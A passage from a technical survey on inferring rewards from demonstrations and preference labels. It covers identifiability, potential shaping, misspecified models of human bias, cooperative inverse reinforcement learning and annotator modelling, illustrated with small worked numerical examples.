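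A perfect demonstrator reveals less about its reward than a noisy one. If the commuter turns right every day, the observer learns only that the right-hand route is at least as good. It could be better by 3 minutes or by 300. If the commuter turns right on 95% of days and the observer knows the rationality parameter, the gap must be about 3 minutes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that optimal behaviour fits every reward under which the same actions are best. Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and one further ambiguity, which arises when an action has several possible outcomes.

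Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) distinguished weak from strong identifiability in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under weak identifiability, an observer can recover the reward of each complete journey from a given start, up to a constant. Under strong identifiability, the observer can do the same for each single action in each state. They proved that weak identifiability always holds for a maximum-entropy demonstrator with a fixed starting point in an environment without chance. The ratio of two journeys' probabilities then gives the difference between their rewards, as it did for the commuter's three routes. In the two-stage commute, which also meets these conditions, an observer can work out that the village route is worse by 3 but not how that difference divides between the stages.

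Random transitions can make even weak identifiability impossible. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action sends the agent to a random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent can't do anything to reach that state more often, so it acts at random, just as it would if all states had the same reward.

A fixed deadline can help an observer infer the reward. If the demonstrator always stops after the same number of steps, and the reward does not change over time, the potential of the final state no longer has to be zero, and a shaping bonus that favours some final states over others changes behaviour. Kim and colleagues found conditions under which an observer can then recover the reward of every step up to a single constant, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to environments that involve chance. One condition is that the demonstrator could reach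 every state in the same number of steps. Someone who must alternate between home and the office does not meet this condition. Adding 1 to every reward at home and subtracting 1 from every reward at the office would not change any choice, because every schedule of a given length contains the same number of visits to each.

### When the roads change

Potential shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, but the ambiguity can still lead to wrong recommendations when the roads change. If the council extends the left road so that it ends at the bridge, the commuter can reach the office in 7 minutes by turning left, against 12 by turning right. A program that learned the shaped rewards for each turn still recommends turning right, because it adds −11 and −9 for the left route, a total of −20, and −3 and −9 for the right one, a total of −12.

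This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem. If someone recalculated the bonus for the left road's new destination, it would be 7 instead of −6, the left route would total −7, and the program would choose correctly. But a program that stores one reward for "turn left at home" has mixed the length of the road with the value of the place it used to lead to, and the old demonstrations provide no way to separate the two.

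The ambiguity about chance outcomes causes a similar failure. Suppose a ferry takes 10 minutes on half of all days and 30 on the rest, and the road round the lake takes 25. The ferry averages 20 minutes, so the commuter prefers it. A reward of −40 for a fast crossing and zero for a slow one has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. If a better boat then makes every crossing take 10 minutes, the true reward still favours the ferry, but the other reward favours the road.

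Skalse and colleagues proved that, when the environment changes, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give any chosen score to each action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof needs rewards that depend on where an action leads. Restricting the reward to a simpler form removes that freedom, so a 2018 method called AIRL makes the reward depend on the state alone, which works only if the true reward has that form too.

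A more direct remedy is to observe the demonstrator in a second environment. After the council extends the left road, the real commuter starts turning left, so the observer can reject the shaped reward. From the two sets of choices together, the observer can also infer that the left road is 5 minutes shorter than the right and that the village is 8 minutes further from the office than the bridge. Observing a more impatient commuter with the same tastes would also work. If the second stage of the trip counted only half, then even before the extension the true reward would favour the left road (−10 against −11), while the shaped reward would favour the right (−7.5 against −13).

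Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments with the same reward is generally enough to recover that reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ sufficiently in their transition probabilities or discount factors. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a pair fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second turns the true reward into the same alternative, because no amount of behaviour in the two can then rule that alternative out. Pairs that only narrowly avoid this failure are of little practical use, since small errors in the estimated action probabilities cause large errors in the recovered reward.

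### Three answers to one prompt

These difficulties don't arise when a language model gives one answer and stops, because the answer doesn't lead to a new state with its own value. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula, which removes the terms for future states and leaves one unknown constant $v$ for each prompt.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and only three answers are possible. The reference model gives "Sydney" with probability 0.5, "I don't know" with 0.3 and "Canberra" with 0.2. The demonstrator gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Assume the demonstrator behaves like the best policy under RLHF's objective, with some unknown reward and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 1. As in the derivation of DPO, the log-ratios then give the rewards, up to a constant:

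$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} = -0.92, \qquad \log\frac{0.2}{0.3} = -0.41, \qquad \log\frac{0.6}{0.2} = 1.10$$

The demonstrator gives "Sydney" and "I don't know" equally often, but "I don't know" has the higher reward because the reference model was less likely to produce it. The constant can be different for every prompt, so the scores can be used to rank answers to one question, but not to compare a good answer to a hard question with a mediocre answer to an easy one. Dividing the reward among the tokens of an answer would bring back the ambiguity caused by shaping, since many divisions have the same total.

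Preference labels also leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. With these rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" 88% of the time, "Canberra" to "I don't know" 82% of the time, and "I don't know" to "Sydney" 62.5% of the time. An observer who knew these percentages exactly could recover the same three numbers, up to that constant.

Labels can reveal more than demonstrations when annotators compare parts of a task. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of fragments, including single steps, can determine the reward of every possible step if the annotators are Boltzmann-rational. A person who compares the left road alone with the right road alone reveals the 5-minute difference that the commuter's trips don't show. Comparisons of complete trips leave most of the shaping ambiguity. Chatbot labels usually compare whole answers to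 the same prompt, so for a single answer, ideal demonstrations and ideal labels reveal the same information about the reward.

To infer a reward from demonstrations, a developer needs the right $\beta$ and the right reference distribution. Learning from preference labels doesn't require a reference distribution, but it does require a correct model of how annotators choose, including how often they pick the worse answer.

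Demonstrations and preference labels also differ in what a limited amount of data covers. A thousand demonstrations will probably not contain an abusive answer that the demonstrator gives once in a million times. They also can't distinguish it well from an answer given once in 10,000 times, although the two differ in reward by 4.6 if their reference probabilities are equal. A developer who collects labels can show the abusive answer to annotators. Their labels will show that it is bad, but not how bad if they all agree. Real collections often have only one demonstration per prompt, so the probabilities of all other answers depend on how the model generalises from other prompts.

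The next table shows the rewards a developer would infer from the same demonstrations under different assumptions, if the first row is the truth.

| Assumption | "Sydney" | "I don't know" | "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference, $\beta = 1$ | −0.92 | −0.41 | 1.10 |
| Correct reference, $\beta = 2$ | −1.83 | −0.81 | 2.20 |
| Correct reference, $\beta = 0.5$ | −0.46 | −0.20 | 0.55 |
| Equal reference probabilities, $\beta = 1$ | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.59 |
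| Reference of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, $\beta = 1$ | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.00 |

A wrong $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the gaps between rewards but keeps their order. If the developer assumes $\beta = 2$ and then trains the reference model with the same value, the errors cancel and the result is the demonstrator's own policy. If training uses $\beta = 1$ instead, the doubled rewards raise the probability of "Canberra" from 60% to 89%. Assuming $\beta = 0.5$ and training with $\beta = 1$ gives it a probability of 38%.

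A wrong reference is more dangerous because it can change the order of the answers' rewards. In the last row, the developer believes the demonstrator started from a model that gave "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 10%. The demonstrations then look like a shift towards "Sydney", which gets the highest reward. Training from the assumed reference would reproduce the demonstrator exactly and hide the mistake. But a program that used this reward to choose among several drafts would pick "Sydney", and training the actual reference model with this reward would raise "Sydney" from 50% to 71%.

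### Acting on what remains unknown

If several rewards fit the data, a developer can add a rule for choosing one. Economists often fix the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, at zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this to other conventions, such as fixing the average reward in each state. The convention doesn't affect which policy looks better in the original environment, but once the environment changes, it becomes a factual assumption about the demonstrator that may be false. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the simplest compatible reward, meaning the one that changes least often over time or needs the fewest features. Simplicity doesn't always single out one reward, since, as they note, someone who walks from A to B may like B or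 dislike A.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, avoid picking a reward at all. They keep every reward that fits the data, called the feasible set, and choose the action whose loss would be smallest if the worst of these rewards were true:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathcal{L}(r,x)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set, $x$ is whatever the developer has to choose, and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

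The commuter who always chose route C values an hour at somewhere between 15 and 45 dollars. Suppose a new road saves 10 minutes for a 4-dollar toll. Taking the road loses 1.50 dollars if an hour is worth 15 dollars, and avoiding it loses 3.50 dollars if an hour is worth 45. A planner who had settled on 20 dollars an hour, which also fits the data, would avoid the road and risk the larger loss. The robust plan is to take the road on 70% of days, which limits the average loss to 1.05 dollars a day for any value in the range.

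Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. A developer can use it to decide whether to go ahead or collect more data, which a single inferred reward doesn't allow. The drawback is that the method guards against every reward that fits the data, including some that may be very improbable. A Bayesian who thought all values from 15 to 45 equally likely would use the average, 30 dollars, and take the road every day. So far the method is mostly a framework, since their algorithm only judges how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it in one proof-of-concept experiment.

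The feasible set itself has a weakness, as Lazzati and colleagues showed in the paper on reward compatibility. A reward is either in the set or not, and estimating the boundary takes too much data when there are very many states. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a grade:

$$\text{gap}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{E}(r)$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the best total reward that any policy could achieve under $r$ and $J^E(r)$ is what the expert achieves. The smaller the gap, the more compatible the reward. At 50 dollars an hour, route C would cost the commuter 33 cents more than route B, and at 120 dollars an hour it would cost 5 dollars more. The feasible set excludes both values alike, but the first might be a small error of estimation and the second is plainly wrong.

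Lazzati and colleagues proved that a program that can explore the environment can estimate these gaps efficiently. In small environments, the exploration their guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of states. In large environments where a list of features describes both rewards and transitions, it grows with the square of the number of features, regardless of the number of states. Grading rewards by these gaps doesn't remove the underlying ambiguity, because the true commuting reward, the shaped one and a reward of zero everywhere all have a gap of zero.

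### Choosing where to watch

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for choosing which environments to use, a question that Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves open. The choice matters because demonstrations can be harder to obtain than new environments. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The algorithm first observes the expert in each available environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for good behaviour.

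They proved that after the first phase the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, a further error may remain if good behaviour there depends on an aspect of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations in the available environments can't remove that error.

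In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave every method 100 demonstrations. They then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. In the "uniform" sets, rewards learned in one environment transferred badly to all the others, and in the "mixed" sets they transferred well to some and badly to others. The losses, multiplied by 100, were:

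| Method | Uniform sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. The usual argument that rewards carry over to new circumstances therefore did not hold here until the learner had seen a variety of environments. In the uniform sets, this variety accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and actively choosing the environments added little. Active choice mattered much more in the mixed sets, because many of the environments repeated information that others had already provided.

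In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the other squares are equally good. The version that did best in both experiments skips the first phase, which the proof requires.

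These environments are tiny, and the simulated experts chose actions exactly as the algorithm assumed, with a degree of randomness it was given in advance. If the assumed randomness is wrong, Villin and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the behaviour that is optimal under the model.

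## What has to be assumed about the demonstrator: results from 2015 to 2026

Real people are harder to model than the simulated experts of Villin and colleagues. A person's behaviour depends both on what they want and on how they choose, which includes what they believe, how far ahead they plan and which temptations they give in to. An observer sees only the behaviour, so a method has to assume something about how the person chooses in order to infer the reward. Misspecification is a mismatch between that assumption and how the person actually chooses.

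The smallest case has two options. Suppose someone faces the same choice many times and picks option 1 in 80% of trials. If this person is Boltzmann-rational with rationality parameter $\alpha$, then

$$\alpha\,(r_1 - r_2) = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

The trials determine the product on the left but neither of its factors.

| How the person chooses | $r_1 - r_2$ | What the person wants |
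|---|---|---|
| Rationality 1 | 1.39 | Option 1 |
| Rationality 2 | 0.69 | Option 1 |
| Rationality −1: tends to pick the worse option | −1.39 | Option 2 |
| Habit, whatever the rewards | Any number | Unknown |

The top two rows differ only in scale, which is the familiar ambiguity. The third row is more serious, because if it is correct, a program meant to help this person should do the opposite of what it would do under the other two. Watching the demonstrator in more environments resolved much of the ambiguity under a correct model, but it doesn't help here. Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ and of every reward leaves every predicted choice the same, no matter how many pairs of options the demonstrator chooses between.

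### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this observation into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. They assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy $\pi$. A pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R)=\pi$. For any policy $\pi$, every reward function fits when paired with the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, which is the habit in the last row of the table. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

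A helper in this position can't rule out a large loss by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the helper does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function. If one of two options has a reward of 1 and the other −1, but the helper doesn't know which is which, always supplying the first option risks a loss of 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever option is better, and no other plan guarantees a smaller average loss.

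Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help, measuring the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They found three absurd pairs that fit any policy and are about as simple as a fitting pair can be:

- The planner always produces $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
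- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.

These three pairs are simple because a program that outputs any fitting pair contains everything needed to compute $\pi$, and a few more lines turn $\pi$ into one of them. One more line also turns the true pair $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$, which describes a person who has the opposite wishes and pursues them in exactly the wrong way. The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, because in a contrived language the program for any chosen pair could be a single character.

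The rest of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of those buyers must give the strength of this bias and explain why it seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements vary with the order of the questions.

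This evidence is weaker than the proofs. The reasonable pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate behaviour as complicated as a human's. The argument also seems to prove too much, since it would apply equally to physics, where a "law" could just list everything that has ever happened, and few physicists would worry about that. But even if simplicity does eliminate the absurd pairs, the true pair and its mirror image differ by about one line of code, which is a weak basis for deciding what someone wants. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, partly accepts the comparison with physics. It doesn't matter which of two physical theories someone uses if they make identical predictions for all possible data, but two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can require opposite actions from a helper.

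Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers supplying them through a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias. If this works, the examples enable a program to understand everything people have written about psychology and learn the rest from there. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the program treats a psychology paper only as more human behaviour to predict, rather than as a source of information about people.

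Sammy Martin, commenting on the essay, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to act more impatiently than their stated preferences suggest, so a difference between the two is a clue to bias. This requires fewer assumptions, but someone must still decide that the preference is whatever the two have in common.

### Ignorance and temptation

Two years before this general argument, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had shown how to build particular human failings into the model of the demonstrator. They began with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is $d$ steps away counts for

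$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, where $k$ measures impatience. Someone with $k=1$, counting in days, takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind.

Their demonstrators walk through a small grid to find a place to eat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice is 5 minutes from a vegetarian café, and the road to it passes a doughnut shop after 3 minutes. Another branch of the shop is 2 minutes away in a different direction. The café is worth 24, a doughnut is worth 10, and $k=1$ with time in minutes. At the start, the café counts for $24/6 = 4$ and the nearer doughnut for $10/3 = 3.3$, so Alice sets off for the café. When she reaches the shop on the way, the doughnut counts for its full 10 and the café, now 2 minutes away, counts for $24/3 = 8$, so she goes in for a doughnut.

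Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A sophisticated demonstrator, Beth, has the same tastes but knows she would change her mind at the door. If a detour gets her to the café in 6 minutes without passing the shop, she takes it. Someone who just wanted to reach their favourite food quickly would take neither route. They would go to the nearer branch if they preferred doughnuts, or straight to the café if they preferred that.

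Their program assigns probabilities to combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type (naive, sophisticated or neither), and updates them together by Bayes' theorem. Beliefs matter because Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, and she may have wanted noodles without knowing it was closed. The more probability the program assigns to her having believed the shop was open, the higher the value of noodles that best fits her route.

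In one test, the demonstrator went to a doughnut shop in two episodes and to the café in one. A model that allowed only random errors inferred a preference for doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that the demonstrator preferred the café, treating the doughnut visits as giving in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% also thought the demonstrator preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split and is only weak evidence that people reason like the model. Another test gave a stronger result. After seeing evidence that the walker liked the café, 120 people rated explanations of routes like Alice's and Beth's. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation for Beth's. All these tests compare the model with human judgement, which Evans and colleagues hoped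 to replace with a better standard.

### When the model is wrong

In a later essay on misspecification, Steinhardt and Evans showed how badly a method can go wrong when it ignores the demonstrator's tendency to procrastinate. In their example, someone has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a reward of $-1$, finishing brings an unknown reward $R$, and finishing earlier is slightly better. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but this person does it on the last day, as many people do.

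They ran Bayesian inference on this behaviour with two models. The first assumed a rational demonstrator with an unknown amount of random error. After six days of delay, it assigned almost all probability to $R$ being below 1, which would mean the person didn't care about the task. When the person finally did the work, the whole sequence fit this model only as very random behaviour, so after nine days of observation the estimate was back to about where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

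A method can also infer the wrong reward if it makes wrong assumptions about what the demonstrator knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a method that assumes full knowledge concludes that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, the same method may conclude that they like resetting it. A method that is wrong about which actions were available may infer that a person disliked an action they couldn't take.

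A model can predict behavior well and still have these errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets some detail of the plan wrong could easily predict worse, so choosing the model that predicts best could select the wrong reward.

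In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano defines the "easy" problem as the one that remains with unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. Under these conditions, a program could predict exactly what a person would do in any situation, including every mistake. But Christiano wants a policy that is better than the one it learned from, so the program also needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and the predictions do not identify them. This is an informal version of Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty, and it applies whenever developers want a system to outperform its demonstrators.

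### Learning the bias from data

A program might be able to learn how people choose as well as what they want, so that nobody has to list every human bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and returning actions. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the network can't learn this from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues tried two additional assumptions. In one version, the observer knows the true reward in some tasks, learns from those how the demonstrator chooses, and uses this to infer the reward in the rest. In the other, the network begins as an approximately optimal planner and training then adjusts it together with the reward, which assumes that the demonstrator is not too far from rational.

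Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated demonstrators in grid worlds, with biases such as short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. Learning the planner could produce better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the learned planner was a neural network, which only approximates planning, and replacing an exact planner with it lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about particular biases.

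*Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) separated the effect of a demonstrator's bias from the effect of the observer not knowing about it. The paper simulated many kinds of irrational demonstrator by altering the equation that defines optimal planning. Treating a systematically biased demonstrator as if their errors were random could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. But an observer with the correct model of the bias could learn more from an irrational demonstrator than from a rational one.

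Alice shows how this is possible. Suppose the observer knows that she is naive, that $k=1$ and that a doughnut is worth 10 to her, but not what the café is worth to her. She set out for the café, so it is worth more than 20, because otherwise she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop. She gave in at the door, so it is worth less than 30. A perfectly patient person who walks straight to the café reveals only that it is worth more than 10.

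*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a related advantage of uncertainty when people make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts and weigh one kind of mistake against the other. For example, a doctor who minds missing an illness nine times as much as treating a healthy patient should treat anyone whose chance of being ill exceeds 10%. An observer can learn this threshold only from doubtful cases, because any threshold leads to the same decision when a patient is obviously ill or obviously healthy. The paper proves that with enough uncertainty an observer can identify the exact trade-off even when the decisions are not optimal, provided the departures from the optimum meet certain conditions.

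### How much error a method can tolerate

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so in practice we need to know how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes harmful. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate looked for exact conditions under which a wrong model still yields a reward that leads to the right behaviour.

A method that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator treats more frequent actions as better, so under the inferred reward the best action in each state is the one the demonstrator takes most often. The reward therefore leads to the right behaviour if and only if the demonstrator's most frequent action is the best one in every state, however the remaining probabilities are distributed. In the 80% example, the method identifies the better option from anyone who picks it more than half the time, although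 it may be wrong about how much better that option is.

This is considerable tolerance for random error, but it doesn't extend to the biases that worried Steinhardt and Evans. Someone who postpones a worthwhile task on eight days out of nine takes the worse action most of the time. So does a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, an example from Evans and colleagues. A method that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates less, since it treats even rare mistakes as evidence about the reward.

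Skalse and Abate also proved that the standard methods have no general tolerance for a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment. This is because a method that gets either one wrong may return a reward with potential-shaping bonuses that don't cancel, as happened in the commuter example when the council extended the left road.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. If option 1 is better by 0.01 and the rationality parameter is 1, the demonstrator picks it 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if option 2 is better by the same amount. A bias that shifts behaviour by half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Their measure counts this as a complete reversal, even though a mistake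 about such a small gap may matter little, because it ignores the overall size of rewards, which is often unidentifiable. The result is a worst case over all reward functions and doesn't show how often real demonstrators produce errors of this size.

### Demonstrators who are teaching

The work described so far assumes that demonstrators act as they would if no machine were learning from them. People who know that one is may act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

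In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$, the value of a paperclip, is 0.53. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, because they are worth 1.06 and one of each product is worth 1.00. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is above a half and makes 90 more paperclips, for a total value of $92 \times 0.53 = 48.8$. A person who is teaching makes one of each instead, to show that the two products are about equally valuable. The robot then makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. For every $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, making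 one of each is therefore the better demonstration, even though two of the more valuable product would be worth slightly more on their own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated navigation task. An expert who just did the task went to the place with the highest reward, and the robot learned little about the reward elsewhere. In an instructive demonstration, the expert also visited another place with high reward, which gave the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function.

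Reading teaching as ordinary behaviour can cause mistakes too. Suppose the person who normally picks option 1 in 80% of trials picks it in 99% when a robot is watching, to make the preference clear. A method that assumes ordinary choices and rationality 1 infers a reward gap of 4.60 instead of 1.39, and will give up over three times too much to obtain option 1. A method that corrects for exaggeration can just as easily make the opposite mistake, inferring a gap of 1.39 for someone who isn't teaching and really has a gap of 4.60. Written demonstrations for chatbots are closer to teaching than to ordinary behaviour, since the writers know their answers serve as examples.

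### Bounds in place of a model, and beliefs

A method can also assume only a limit on how much reward a demonstrator's errors lose, without describing how the demonstrator errs. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, set a separate limit for each of several imperfect demonstrators. They keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total by no more than that demonstrator's limit. Lazzati and colleagues used the same shortfall to grade rewards.

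Suppose two options have rewards between 0 and 1, and a person picks option 1 in 80% of trials. Suppose also that this person loses at most 0.1 per trial on average, compared with always picking the better option. If option 1 is better by $g$, the average loss is $0.2g$, so $g$ is at most 0.5. If option 2 is better by $g$, the average loss is $0.8g$, so $g$ is at most 0.125. The bound therefore rules out a strong preference for option 2 without any model of the person's errors, but it doesn't determine which option is better.

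Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards, and none of them needs to be close to optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved that demonstrators who are each good at something different can together identify the rewards that make the best policy optimal, provided they cover enough of the task. In their experiment, a 20-by-20 grid had 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew about only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, but with a maximum-entropy method it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. The maximum-entropy method assigned higher reward to more frequent behaviour, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given portal.

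They obtained a similar but smaller difference with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. Five artificial demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made wrong calls to the other four. They checked how often the learned scores were higher for a correct answer than for one with at most one wrong call. Their method averaged 70%, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

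The bounds serve as a normative assumption here. Someone who reliably picks the worse option needs a large bound, and a large bound allows almost any reward. In practice nobody may know the bounds, so Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest adjusting them while checking performance on held-out data. That requires some other measure of good performance, which the developer often lacks. Their method also has to choose one reward from the set, and it chooses the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy that the developer assumes is poor.

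An observer must also make assumptions about the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust say that economists and IRL researchers both assume people maximise expected reward given what they believe about the consequences of their actions. If those beliefs are unknown, different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the earlier example, the ferry takes 10 or 30 minutes and the road takes 25. A commuter who always drives may dislike boats, or may care only about time and believe that the ferry is slow on more than three quarters of days, which would make the road seem faster on average. Showing the commuter the ferry's records would help distinguish these explanations, because the records should change only a mistaken belief. An observer who can't do this must assume that the commuter knows how often the ferry is slow, or put a prior on beliefs as Evans and colleagues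 did.

### Annotators also choose

Learning from preference labels also requires a model of the person. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a method can treat many kinds of evidence about rewards as Boltzmann-rational choices from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. This set contains everything the demonstrator could have done in the case of a demonstration, and the two outputs on the annotator's screen in the case of a preference label, where setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the Bradley-Terry model. The paper also treats corrections to a robot's movements and the decision to switch it off as choices of this kind.

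The 80% example therefore applies unchanged to annotators. If 80% of them prefer answer A to answer B, A may be better by 1.39 or by 0.69, or it may be worse by 1.39 and contain something that systematically misleads them. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also covers labels, since labelling is behaviour.

The two kinds of data differ more in what the developer knows about $\mathcal{C}$. The developer has a record of the options an annotator chose between, but not of the options a demonstrator had, and a method that assumes the wrong set will misinterpret the choice. For example, a method that includes every possible email in $\mathcal{C}$ will treat a better email as worse than the one written, even if the writer never thought of the better one or lacked the skill to write it. An annotator can recognise a good email without being able to write one, so labels need a weaker assumption about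 ability. When a language model writes the demonstrations, its abilities and habits replace the human writer's.

Learning from labels requires a stronger assumption than learning from demonstrations about what the person can check. The student who writes to a professor knows whether the hospital stay happened, but an annotator comparing two drafts usually doesn't. Temptation probably distorts demonstrations more than labels, if Martin is right that people are less impatient in what they approve of than in what they do. Someone who smokes on 80% of days might, when asked, prefer a day without cigarettes 80% of the time. With rationality 1, the inferred reward for smoking is 1.39 higher than for abstaining if we use the demonstrations, and 1.39 lower if we use the labels. Most people would trust the labels here, but they would be relying on what they already believe about addiction.

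## Training a classifier to supply the reward, 2016 to 2018

The early IRL methods needed a lot of computation. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm and Abbeel and Ng's both solve the whole planning problem again after each change to the reward weights. This is practical for a road map, but not for a simulated humanoid with 17 controls, which may need millions of steps of practice each time it learns to walk. The designer also had to list the reward features by hand.

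Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a method should infer a reward if the user only wants a policy. Their method, GAIL, trains a discriminator to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's behaviour and rewards the learner for behaving like the demonstrator.

### How GAIL works

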